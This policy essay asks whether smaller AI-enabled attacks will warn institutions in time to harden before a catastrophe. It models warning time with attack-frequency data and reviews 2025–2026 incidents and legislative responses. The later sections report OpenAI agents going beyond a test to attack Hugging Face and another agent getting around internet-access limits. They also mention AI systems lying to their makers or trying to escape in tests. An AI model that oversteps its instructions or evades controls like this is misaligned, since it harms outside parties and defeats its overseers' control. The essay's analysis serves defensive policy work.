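Anthropic's warning was useful mainly because the company withheld the model while defenders worked. If a developer first announces the same ability by releasing an open-weight model, attackers and defenders learn of it on the same day, and defenders have no time to prepare.

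## Will smaller AI attacks come before a catastrophic one?

Unless a developer gives notice of a new capability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, an institution that wants proof has to wait for an attack. It then relies on a small attack coming before a catastrophic one, early enough to leave time for hardening.

The chance that smaller AI attacks come before a catastrophic one depends on the attackers and on how much their attacks vary in size. Institutions might not respond to a small attack, but suppose for now that they start hardening as soon as they recognise one.

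### A model of warning time

Suppose that, for one kind of attack, such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids, smaller attacks happen an average of w times a year and catastrophic ones c times a year. Attacks happen at random times, independently of one another. Defenders finish hardening H years after the first smaller attack, and no catastrophic attack can succeed after that.

A smaller attack has to come first. Smaller attacks make up w/(w + c) of the total, so that is also the chance that the first attack is a smaller one. Then H years have to pass without a catastrophe, and for random events with a yearly rate of c, the chance of that is e^(−cH). The chance that a warning comes and leaves enough time is the product of the two:

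P = w/(w + c) × e^(−cH)

If w = 0.5 and c = 0.05, there is on average one smaller attack every two years and one catastrophe every twenty. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either. The chance that a smaller attack comes first is then 91%. If hardening takes five years, the chance that no catastrophe happens in that time is 78%, so P is 71%. In the other 29% of cases, the catastrophe comes without warning (9%) or after the warning but before hardening is finished (20%). At these rates, slow hardening is a bigger danger than having no warning.

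Some smaller attacks provide no warning because the victim hides them or mistakes them for something else. If institutions recognise only one in five of the smaller attacks, the effective value of w falls to 0.1.

| | Hardening takes 5 years | Hardening takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, without waiting | 78% | 98% |
| Wait for the first smaller attack | 71% | 89% |
| Wait, but recognise only one smaller attack in five | 52% | 65% |

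The first row is an upper limit, because an institution that waits for a small attack cannot do better than one that starts at once, however many small attacks there are. When hardening takes five years, waiting lowers the chance of finishing in time by 7 percentage points if every smaller attack is recognisable and by 26 if one in five is. Whether the money saved by waiting is worth that risk depends on the cost of hardening.

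Expert estimates provide a rough check on c. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who estimated a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI-related weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 under business as usual, and 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Spread over four or five years, that is roughly 5% or 3% a year. A c of 0.05 is therefore consistent with their estimates, but the experts may have been reluctant to give small numbers. Even with precautions, they put all 24 risks in the survey at 5% or more, and they gave environmental harm the same 12% as weapons and cyberattacks.

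### How many small attacks for each large one?

The ratio of w to c is easier to estimate than either rate, because records of past attacks contain many small ones and a few large ones. The longest such records concern terrorism. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young examined 7,088 attacks from 1968 to 2004 that killed or injured at least one person. They found that the frequency of large attacks followed a power law, falling by a fixed factor each time the size grew by a given factor.

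A power law is the best-known heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than everyday experience suggests. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as average. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) calculated that if Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the same average, about 10,000 people would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

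Clauset and Woodard (2012, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*) fitted a power law to 13,274 deadly attacks. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the chance of at least x deaths was roughly proportional to x^(−1.4), so attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than those that kill at least ten. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed almost six times as many people as the next deadliest in their data. The paper still estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007, so it was not extremely unlikely.

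Cyber losses have even heavier tails. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied how many people's identity records each data breach exposed and found that s was about 0.7 for organisations of every type and size. A breach ten times larger was only about five times rarer. When s is below 1, the average never settles, because a new record event eventually raises it. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports the same property for the money lost in some categories of cyber incident between 2008 and 2020.

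The newest figures come from insurance claims. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort cyber claims from 2020 to 2024 into one-off losses and events that hit at least two organisations. They found more than 150 multi-organisation events with losses below $1 billion and four with larger losses. Because claims do not record a victim's full loss, they measured size by the number of victims, and found that events with ten times as many victims are 5.5 times rarer. This gives an s of 0.74, although one equation in the paper misprints the exponent as 1.74. One of the four largest events, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, was caused by a faulty software update, not an attack.

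These exponents can supply the first half of the model. Suppose that a catastrophe is any attack at least k times as large as the smallest one that counts as a warning. Then catastrophes make up k^(−s) of all the attacks that count, and the chance that a smaller one comes first is

w/(w + c) = 1 − k^(−s)

| Record | s | Catastrophe 10 times larger | Catastrophe 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
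| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 96% | 99.8% |
| Victims of cyber events, from insurance claims | 0.74 | 82% | 97% |
| Identity records lost per breach | 0.7 | 80% | 96% |
| Casualties of chemical and biological attacks | 0.5 | 68% | 90% |

The last row is the least certain because it rests on only 19 attacks in 38 years, and the casualty figure for the largest is too high. The illustrative rates assume ten smaller attacks for every catastrophe. That ratio matches the insurance data if a catastrophe is about 26 times larger than the smallest attack that counts.

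A heavy tail therefore implies many small attacks for each large one, but fewer than a thin tail would. *Dark Speculation* (2025) also treats AI catastrophes as events that occur at a constant rate, each with a random loss. Its simplest case uses a thin-tailed exponential curve, on which only about one event in 22,000 is at least ten times the average size. An institution that assumed this curve would expect thousands of warnings before a disaster, whereas the cyber record suggests five or six.

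Henderson and colleagues also estimated how often large events happen. The largest in their data is the 2023 MOVEit breach. They expect an event that size every four years on average, and one a hundred times larger every 206 years. The rate for the larger event would make c about 0.005, a tenth of the illustrative value, but the margin of error is several times larger than the estimate. The same method predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, whereas one historical list has nine in the past 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of those losses date from before 2005 and that the number of victims is an imprecise guide to losses. If they have underestimated the frequency of the largest events by the same factor of nine, c would be about 0.04.

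### Doubts about the ratio

Curves that fit small attacks equally well can give different probabilities for catastrophic ones. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of an attack like 9/11 at 30% to 35% with a power law, 19% with one rival curve and 11% with another, and their data could not rule out any of the three. In the insurance data, two rival curves fitted slightly but not meaningfully better than the power law. The rival curves make very large events rarer, so the table's figures are cautious on this point.

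A national agency in a rich country may also get fewer warnings for each large attack than the worldwide figures suggest. Clauset and Young found that attacks in the seven largest industrial democracies were much rarer than elsewhere but more often severe. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) later noted that the power law holds across types of weapon and levels of wealth but not within a single region or a single tactic, such as suicide bombing.

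*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a reply to Clauset and Woodard, raises a more basic objection. In 1864, no American president had been killed in office, so a forecast from past rates would have put the expected number over the next 40 years at zero, but assassins killed three in that time. Past rates are a weak guide to rare human acts, and AI misuse has a much shorter history than the presidency.

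The reply also cites research showing that terrorist attacks cluster, with one attack making others more likely for a while. This is a bigger problem for the model than the choice of curve. If attacks cluster, a catastrophe is most likely soon after the first smaller attack, while the institution is still hardening, so the factor e^(−cH) is too optimistic.

### If the capability spreads

The model assumes that c stays constant, but with AI it may not. Suppose a new open-weight model gives many more people the same ability a year after the first smaller attack, and c jumps from 0.05 to 0.3. If hardening takes five years, the chance that the warning leaves enough time falls from 71% to 26%. If it takes six months, the chance stays at 89%, because the work is finished before the jump. A jump within a year is plausible because open-weight models are only a short time behind closed ones on cyber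 tasks.

Small attacks would probably become more common too. If both rates were ten times higher from the start, a smaller attack would still come first 91% of the time. But hardening that took five years would be finished before the catastrophe in only 7% of cases. Hardening that took six months would be finished before it in 71% of cases, the same as five years at the original rates.

Terrorism offers some evidence on whether small and severe attacks become more common together. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the number of deadly attacks a year rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, mainly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%, so severe attacks must have increased about as fast as small ones. Clauset and colleagues had concluded in 2007 that small attacks were becoming more common while the most severe ones were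 not, but in their data the average gap between severe attacks fell from 6.9 days in 1977–1997 to 5.3 days in 1998–2006.

The later finding is better evidence because it uses one definition of "severe" throughout. In the 2007 analysis the threshold rose over time, which hides some of the increase. The database also changed managers in 1998 and began to include many more domestic attacks, so comparisons across that year are unreliable. Still, a war is a different cause from a new tool. AI might mostly help unskilled people carry out small attacks, in which case w would rise faster than c and there would be more warnings per catastrophe.

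### Cyber attacks come in all sizes

Criminals can use the same ransomware against a dentist's office or a pipeline company, and small victims pay too. Attackers also reuse and improve methods, so a technique usually appears in small cases before attackers use it on a large target. Ransomware stopped a gas compression facility fifteen months before the Colonial Pipeline attack, and attackers had tampered with software updates at least three times before SolarWinds.

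People's reactions may also limit the size of cyber attacks. Henderson and colleagues point out that during NotPetya, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers as the news spread. If victims generally react like this, the largest events will be rarer than a power law predicts. It is less clear that people could react in time if AI agents attacked thousands of networks within hours.

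Some attackers have reason to avoid giving warning. A government that plans to disable an enemy's power grid in a war gains nothing by trying the method on a small town first, because defenders would then repair the weakness. The SolarWinds intruders did test their method, but they used harmless code that nobody noticed. Attacks by criminals are therefore much better warnings of other criminal attacks than of attacks by states.

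### Engineered pathogens may give no small warning

*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, argues that harm need not grow in proportion to ability. It gives the example that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The essay is mainly about AI systems that escape control, but contagious diseases show a similar jump in harm.

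Suppose an attacker infects 100 people with a disease. If each patient infects 0.5 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 200 cases, and doctors may never recognise it as an attack. If each infects two, and nothing slows the spread, the tenth round of infections alone has more than 100,000 cases. A small difference in how easily the disease spreads separates an outbreak that may go unrecognised from a disaster. This leaves little room for an attack of moderate size, so the first attack anyone notices may be the catastrophic one.

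Failed attempts could still serve as warnings if people noticed them. The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to release botulinum toxin three times between April 1990 and March 1995 and failed each time, according to *Biosecurity Threat Posed by Botulinum Toxin*. *Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's first laboratory for making toxins, which was running by 1990.

In the summer of 1993 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim et al., 2004) reports that residents made 118 complaints about foul smells on 1 July alone. Officials collected samples but did not test them for bacteria, because they found no obvious danger to health and did not suspect a weapon. The public learned of the anthrax release in May 1996, when the cult's leader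 appeared in court. In 1999, investigators asked 39 local clinics and hospitals about anthrax cases from that time and found none.

The cult's chemical attacks were easier to notice but no easier to understand. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police misread this warning, at first suspecting a local man whose wife was among the injured. Nine months later the cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Small chemical attacks are possible because a chemical does not reproduce, so the harm depends largely on how much the attacker releases and where.

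In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, a moderate-sized biological attack that infected 22 people and killed five. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the harm was limited to people exposed to the spores. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. Such an attacker already has the skill and the material, so the letters were a warning about insiders and anthrax but a poor guide to when an amateur with AI help might produce a contagious disease.

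### What a laboratory trial found

Because a successful release may come without a smaller one before it, much of the early evidence about biological misuse has to come from tests of what AI lets people do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, which both worked for eight weeks on tasks like those involved in making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time with some of their safeguards off.

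Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

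The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. But so few people finished that even a large effect could have gone unnoticed, so it is weak evidence that the models gave no help. It also doesn't show what newer models can do, or how much AI helps people who already have training.

Even a modest effect would matter if c were already high. If AI help raised c by a factor of 1.4 and nothing else changed, the model's 71% would fall to 62%. A factor of 2.6 would lower it to 41%. This assumes that unskilled people account for most of the danger, and neither the trial nor the anthrax letters support that assumption.

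### Counting the warnings

Counting the AI incidents of 2025 in public databases is a poor way to estimate w, because the databases depend largely on press reports and mix deliberate attacks with accidents, fake videos and chatbots' mistakes. Victims of cyber attacks can usually see what the intruder did but not whether an AI model helped. Developers can find misuse on their own services but not on open-weight models that people run on their own computers. A rising count may also reflect only growing interest among journalists.

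Records of biological incidents can have large gaps. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 accidents and deliberate releases, gathered from news reports, books, government records and journals. An earlier review that searched only the medical literature had found three of them. Laboratories and governments have reasons to hide accidents, and Manheim and Lewis call their list a generous underestimate. Only two of the 71 were attacks by people not acting for a state: the Kameido release, which nobody recognised at the time, and the anthrax letters.

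The model's w should be the rate of attacks that other institutions hear about, because an attack that nobody reports can warn only its victim. The choice of what to count as one attack can therefore matter more than underreporting. The terrorism database lists the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events, one for each place, and a hacking campaign against 30 companies could count as one event or 30.

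For cyber attacks, these errors change little. With c = 0.01 and five years of hardening, doubling w from 5 to 10 a year raises the chance of a useful warning by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because a small attack was already almost certain to come first. For attacks with dangerous pathogens, each event matters more. One recognised attack in 42 years gives a 67% chance of a useful warning, and the figure would be 79% if officials had also recognised the Kameido release. Testing the samples in 1993 would have improved estimates of the chance of a warning more than a more exact count of last year's hacking incidents would.

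## Have the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 led to hardening?

The model of warning time assumes that institutions start hardening as soon as they recognise a small attack. Four incidents between 2025 and July 2026 give some evidence on whether they do. Attackers used AI agents in an international espionage campaign and in a breach of Mexican government agencies. Intruders disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, possibly with AI help. In the fourth, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test.

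At least one victim has since closed the opening its intruders used, and Texas has started a programme to help its water utilities. Several new bills are before Congress, but none has become law. None of the four incidents appears to have led to a binding order to harden so far.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In mid-2026, researchers who want governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all humans) published eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead governments to restrain AI developers. Some of these conditions matter less when the aim is hardening.

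| Condition | What it requires | Importance for hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | Met by anything that has already happened |
| Timely | The event comes while prevention is still possible | Essential; it must leave time to build the defence |
| Visceral | People notice the event and it makes an impression | Helpful, above all when voters or customers have to push |
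| Sudden | The harm appears within a short time | Helpful, for the same reason |
| Unexpected | The event lies outside what observers thought plausible | Lower, if the institution already accepts the threat |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Lower, since many defences work against any attacker |
| Backlash | The event turns people against further AI development | None |
| Response ready | A worked-out policy exists, with well-placed advocates | Essential |

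The researchers count a turn towards societal resilience as a failure because it takes pressure off developers. Resilience is the goal of hardening, so the backlash condition does not apply here. Backlash could still help defenders indirectly if it slowed the release of new models, which would lengthen the adaptation buffer.

Attribution to AI also matters less. A water company that takes its pump controls off the internet is safer from intruders, whatever tools they use. But officials who don't know that AI helped with an attack will underestimate how many more to expect, because AI lets less skilled people carry them out. The researchers thought a pandemic would be unlikely to meet the attribution condition. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and proving that AI had helped somebody make a pathogen would be even harder, since the AI's developer might not have kept the relevant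 records.

The idea that an incident must be surprising to prompt hardening seems to conflict with Kingdon's work on policy windows, in which a disaster does most to change policy when it confirms something people already suspected. Both can be right if officials expect the kind of attack but not its size. Before the Colonial Pipeline attack, TSA expected attacks on pipelines, but probably not one that would empty filling stations across several states.

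The researchers did not grade the last condition because it depends on what advocates have prepared, not on the event. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes with hurricanes suggests that prepared experts often decide the outcome, so an assessment of hardening has to include this condition.

Nobody seems to have tested the list against a large set of past events, and two cases count against a strict reading of it. SolarWinds did not meet the condition of being visceral for the public, but it still led to an executive order. Covid-19 met most of the conditions. It caused an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and there were well-known ways to limit the next pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air. Governments have done surprisingly little of this since.

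### Espionage and stolen records

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had partly disrupted an espionage campaign in which Claude Code, its programming agent, did most of the work on its own. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and said the attackers had targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them.

Anthropic could see the AI's part in the attack because the attackers were using its service. Outsiders could check little, and some saw a commercial motive in the warning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it an attempt to have open models regulated out of existence.

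The campaign was timely, since it came five months before Mythos Preview. Specialists had not expected an AI agent to do so much of the work so soon. The campaign was not visceral, because no service stopped and Anthropic did not name the victims. A House committee questioned an Anthropic official at a hearing that December, but no government appears to have ordered protective measures in response.

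Anthropic closed the accounts it had identified and told the victims and the authorities. This protects people only from attackers who use Anthropic's service. The company also explained why it goes on building models that can do this, arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. By the researchers' standard, this argument makes a warning shot fail, because it turns alarm about AI into demand for more AI. The argument is reasonable as far as hardening goes, provided defenders get the tools and use them, as the banks later did with Mythos Preview.

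In the second breach, which ran from 2025 into 2026, attackers used AI coding agents to exploit flaws at nine Mexican government agencies and took large amounts of private data. Investigators could tell from how quickly the attackers rewrote their code that AI was doing much of the work. This kind of evidence is useful because a victim with good records can find it without help from the AI's developer.

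As in SolarWinds, the attackers stole government information, but from the Mexican government rather than the American one. Officials in other countries could treat the breach as Mexico's problem, and there is no sign that another government tightened its defences because of it.

A series of such attacks may also make each new one seem ordinary. Someone who would have been shocked in 2023 by an AI agent that broke into nine government agencies may have read about several similar cases by 2026. The researchers worry more about this habituation with cyber attacks than with pandemics.

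### Minnesota's water systems

In July 2026 intruders attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days. Most of the confirmed cases involved equipment for monitoring and controlling plants remotely, including programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Some utilities switched to manual operation, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*.

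Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, was the worst hit in the early reports. The intruders shut down the controls of its well and treatment plant, which left only the water in the town's tower, normally about two days' supply. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible for a few hours, according to WTOP's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. Plymouth, a city of 80,000, kept its water running throughout.

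Attacks elsewhere did more harm. Attackers targeted over 100 internet-connected US water systems in July 2026, according to a CISA count reported by TechRadar (*CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*), and some places told residents to boil their water. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, a notice to the public dated 30 July 2026, the FBI said utilities had reported problems including flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. The FBI also warned that contractors often set up several utilities' networks in the same way, so a method that works on one may work on the others.

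Officials suspected Iran, with which the United States was in conflict, but had not publicly named a culprit. Investigators also considered whether someone else wanted the attacks to look Iranian.

AI's role in the Minnesota attacks was unconfirmed when the researchers published their conditions, and still seems to be. On 19 August five federal agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers, according to SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that this kind of device had played a key role in the attacks on American water systems. Together, these reports make it more likely that the Minnesota attackers used AI, but do not establish it.

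The utilities' first steps would be the same either way, and CISA's main advice was to take the controllers off the internet. But AI changes how many people can carry out these attacks. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it successfully. Mueller had medium confidence that the same group was behind the American attacks and one on a British power plant. The Telegraph said the British attack had shut the plant down for four days without affecting the country's supply.

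### Water utilities had plenty of warning

The attacks shocked the towns they hit, but specialists had expected them. In 2016 the Justice Department charged Iranian hackers over a cyber attack on a small dam near New York City. Senator Angus King told Congress in 2021 that the weaknesses of water utilities were "an extremely dangerous situation". On 7 April 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI, CISA and the NSA warned that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting control equipment at water systems and had disrupted some of it (EPA 2026). Federal agencies issued another warning the week before the Minnesota attacks.

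EPA had also accepted that warnings were not enough. In March 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect public water systems. Several states and industry groups challenged the policy in court, and EPA withdrew it that October. For water, the recognition lag ended by March 2023. The decision lag has now lasted more than three and a half years, including the months before EPA withdrew the policy.

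TSA ordered pipeline operators to adopt protective measures 74 days after the Colonial Pipeline attack. No federal agency appears to have ordered water utilities to do anything comparable by 12 October, 74 days after the FBI's notice of 30 July. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, but Braham is too small for it to apply.

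On 10 August, two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set security standards for water utilities (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). Republicans and the industry have long fought such standards. TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late* describes what is apparently the same bill, which would give the EPA more money and tools for assessing utilities' security.

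A legal duty would not be enough, because many utilities could not meet it. Philip Stupak, a former assistant national cyber director, says in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) that the United States has about 100,000 water districts, and that small ones typically have one to three technical employees who also do other jobs. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media that such a utility may have one person covering everything from email to the controllers. Another advisory would not give that person more time to act on it. Sabin also quotes a security researcher who complained that federal cuts to cybersecurity and uncertainty over grants were leaving communities more exposed.

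Texas has tried to deal with this shortage. On 31 August Governor Greg Abbott and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, launched Project Watershed 250, which gives utilities free security assessments, help with repairs and defensive tools. It started 32 days after the FBI's notice and 146 days after the April warning. This is the clearest case of hardening among the government responses to the four incidents, although it is voluntary and covers only one state. Its value will depend on how many utilities take part and how many exposed controllers they disconnect.

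Braham's repair was smaller and quicker. The city has since made sure that its control system has no connection to the public internet. The repair was probably cheap, and the city likely needed little persuading after losing its water plant for an hour and a half. The other districts with exposed controllers could make the same repair, but so far they have only read about the kind of incident that prompted it.

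### The breach of Hugging Face

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download, AI agents exceeded their instructions rather than being misused by people. OpenAI was running an internal test that told its models to look for ways of exploiting software. The agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which was not part of the test and which nobody had told them to attack. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026).

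The incident met more of the conditions for a warning than the others did. It was sudden, and its scale surprised even people who study AI. AI's role was not in doubt, because OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. But the incident was not very visceral, since the public lost no service.

The political reaction was also the fastest. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a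 shutdown in certain emergencies. The sponsors probably had much of the bill ready before the disclosure, as Kingdon would expect, since they could hardly have worked it out in two days.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to report an incident within 15 days only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill would cover only systems they offer to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors may have had good reasons for the exception, because a duty to report everything that happens in a security test could discourage developers from testing. But it excludes incidents during testing, where a developer's most capable models are likely to be.

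The act would help against some misuse, because a developer that can cut off its model can stop an attacker who depends on it, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign, but it would not help when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers. It also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new developer could have a very capable model for months before it met the $500 million threshold.

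OpenAI changed its own practice before any law required it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. The repairs were incomplete, as another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. The company then paused more of its work, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These measures protect others from OpenAI's agents, but they do not make Hugging Face, or anyone else, harder for another attacker to break into.

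The grades in the table are rough judgements of how well each of the four incidents meets the conditions that still matter. All four came early enough to be useful if somebody acted on them.

| Condition | Espionage campaign | Mexican agencies | Water utilities | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral | No | Hardly | Yes, locally | Somewhat |
| Sudden | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | To specialists, in its autonomy | Partly | No | Yes |
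| Attributed to AI | Yes, by the developer | Yes, from the attackers' speed | Unconfirmed in Minnesota | Yes, by the developer |
| Response ready | No | No | Yes, but contested since 2023 | Yes, for controlling models |
| Hardening known to have followed | Closed accounts and better detection at Anthropic | None known outside Mexico | Repairs at Braham; free help in Texas | Tighter controls at OpenAI |

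Attributing an incident to AI does not seem to have helped potential victims. They got the most help after the incident in which AI's role was least certain, because people saw it as a problem with water systems and water officials knew what to do about it. People saw the Hugging Face breach as a problem with AI, and most of the proposals that followed were about controlling AI. Four incidents are too few to prove the pattern, but it fits what Birkland found, since each event drew in the specialists who saw it as their field's problem.

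### Statements, bills and binding measures

Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in early September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. House members warned in a letter that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". Letters, inquiries and hearings can keep attention on a subject and uncover documents, but they do not require a developer or a utility to change anything.

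By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one it needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Still, in about two weeks Trump had moved from rejecting guardrails to accepting ones that the companies run themselves.

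Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills on 23 and 24 September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Both were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. These bills are the backlash the researchers were looking for. They would not directly harden any systems, but a pause would give defenders more time.

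| Date | Reaction | Status | Does it harden likely targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | In committee on 26 November | Partly, by letting officials cut off a model during an attack |
| 10 August | Senate bill on water utilities' security | Introduced | Yes, if it passes and utilities can comply |
| 19 August | Five agencies' warning about industrial controllers | Advice | Only where operators follow it |
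| 31 August | Project Watershed 250 in Texas | Voluntary, under way | Yes, for utilities that take part |
| Early September | Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Inquiry | No |
| By 14 September | President rejects guardrails | Statement | No |
| 23 and 24 September | Bills to ban superintelligence | In committee in November | No, but a pause would buy time |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary, unenforceable | Indirectly at most |
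| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Binding | Indirectly, through duties on developers |

State laws are the main binding rules on the list, but they are not reactions to the four incidents. California's governor signed that state's law on advanced AI in September 2025, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, both before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. These laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't require water utilities or government agencies to protect themselves. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026, but many of the AI laws states have passed concern other matters, such as chatbots, hiring and faked videos.

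Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, before the water attacks and the Hugging Face breach, so it was not a reaction to them either.

Since October, Congress has argued mostly about who should regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on overseeing advanced AI from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws with stronger protections, but she had not published the corresponding bill text. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the kill-switch act before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control.

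The Senate did pass one large bill that AI had a part in. On 19 November it voted 62 to 33 to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and to make data centres pay for the energy they use, according to the Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026). It was the first major action in Congress since the midterm elections, in which anger over data centres and electricity prices had helped the Democrats. Voters pay electricity bills every month, but few have ever lost their water supply because of a hacker. Large industry groups also backed the bill, whereas a security mandate for water utilities lacks their support.

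It is too early to call the AI bills failures. Congress took ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack to pass its incident-reporting law, and more than a year after the Exxon Valdez spill to pass the Oil Pollution Act. At either pace, a law prompted by the incidents of summer 2026 would not pass before spring 2027. But open-weight models may match the closed models of July 2026 well before then.

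### Will a clear enough warning ever come?

If Anyone Builds It argues that people waiting for a clear alarm may never get one. According to the essay, some people around 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people were unconcerned. Each test was artificial enough to dismiss, and the next, slightly more alarming one will seem like old news.

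The essay also questions whether a large shock would bring a sensible response. Before Covid-19, some biologists had warned about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Few laboratories do this work, and experts could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, but governments did not agree to stop the experiments. After a biological attack that used AI, developers might argue that the world quickly needed a better AI to defend itself. The essay also mentions the invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with those attacks, but some American officials already wanted to remove it and used the attacks to do so. This example supports the last of the eight conditions, since what governments do after a shock depends heavily on which plans already exist.

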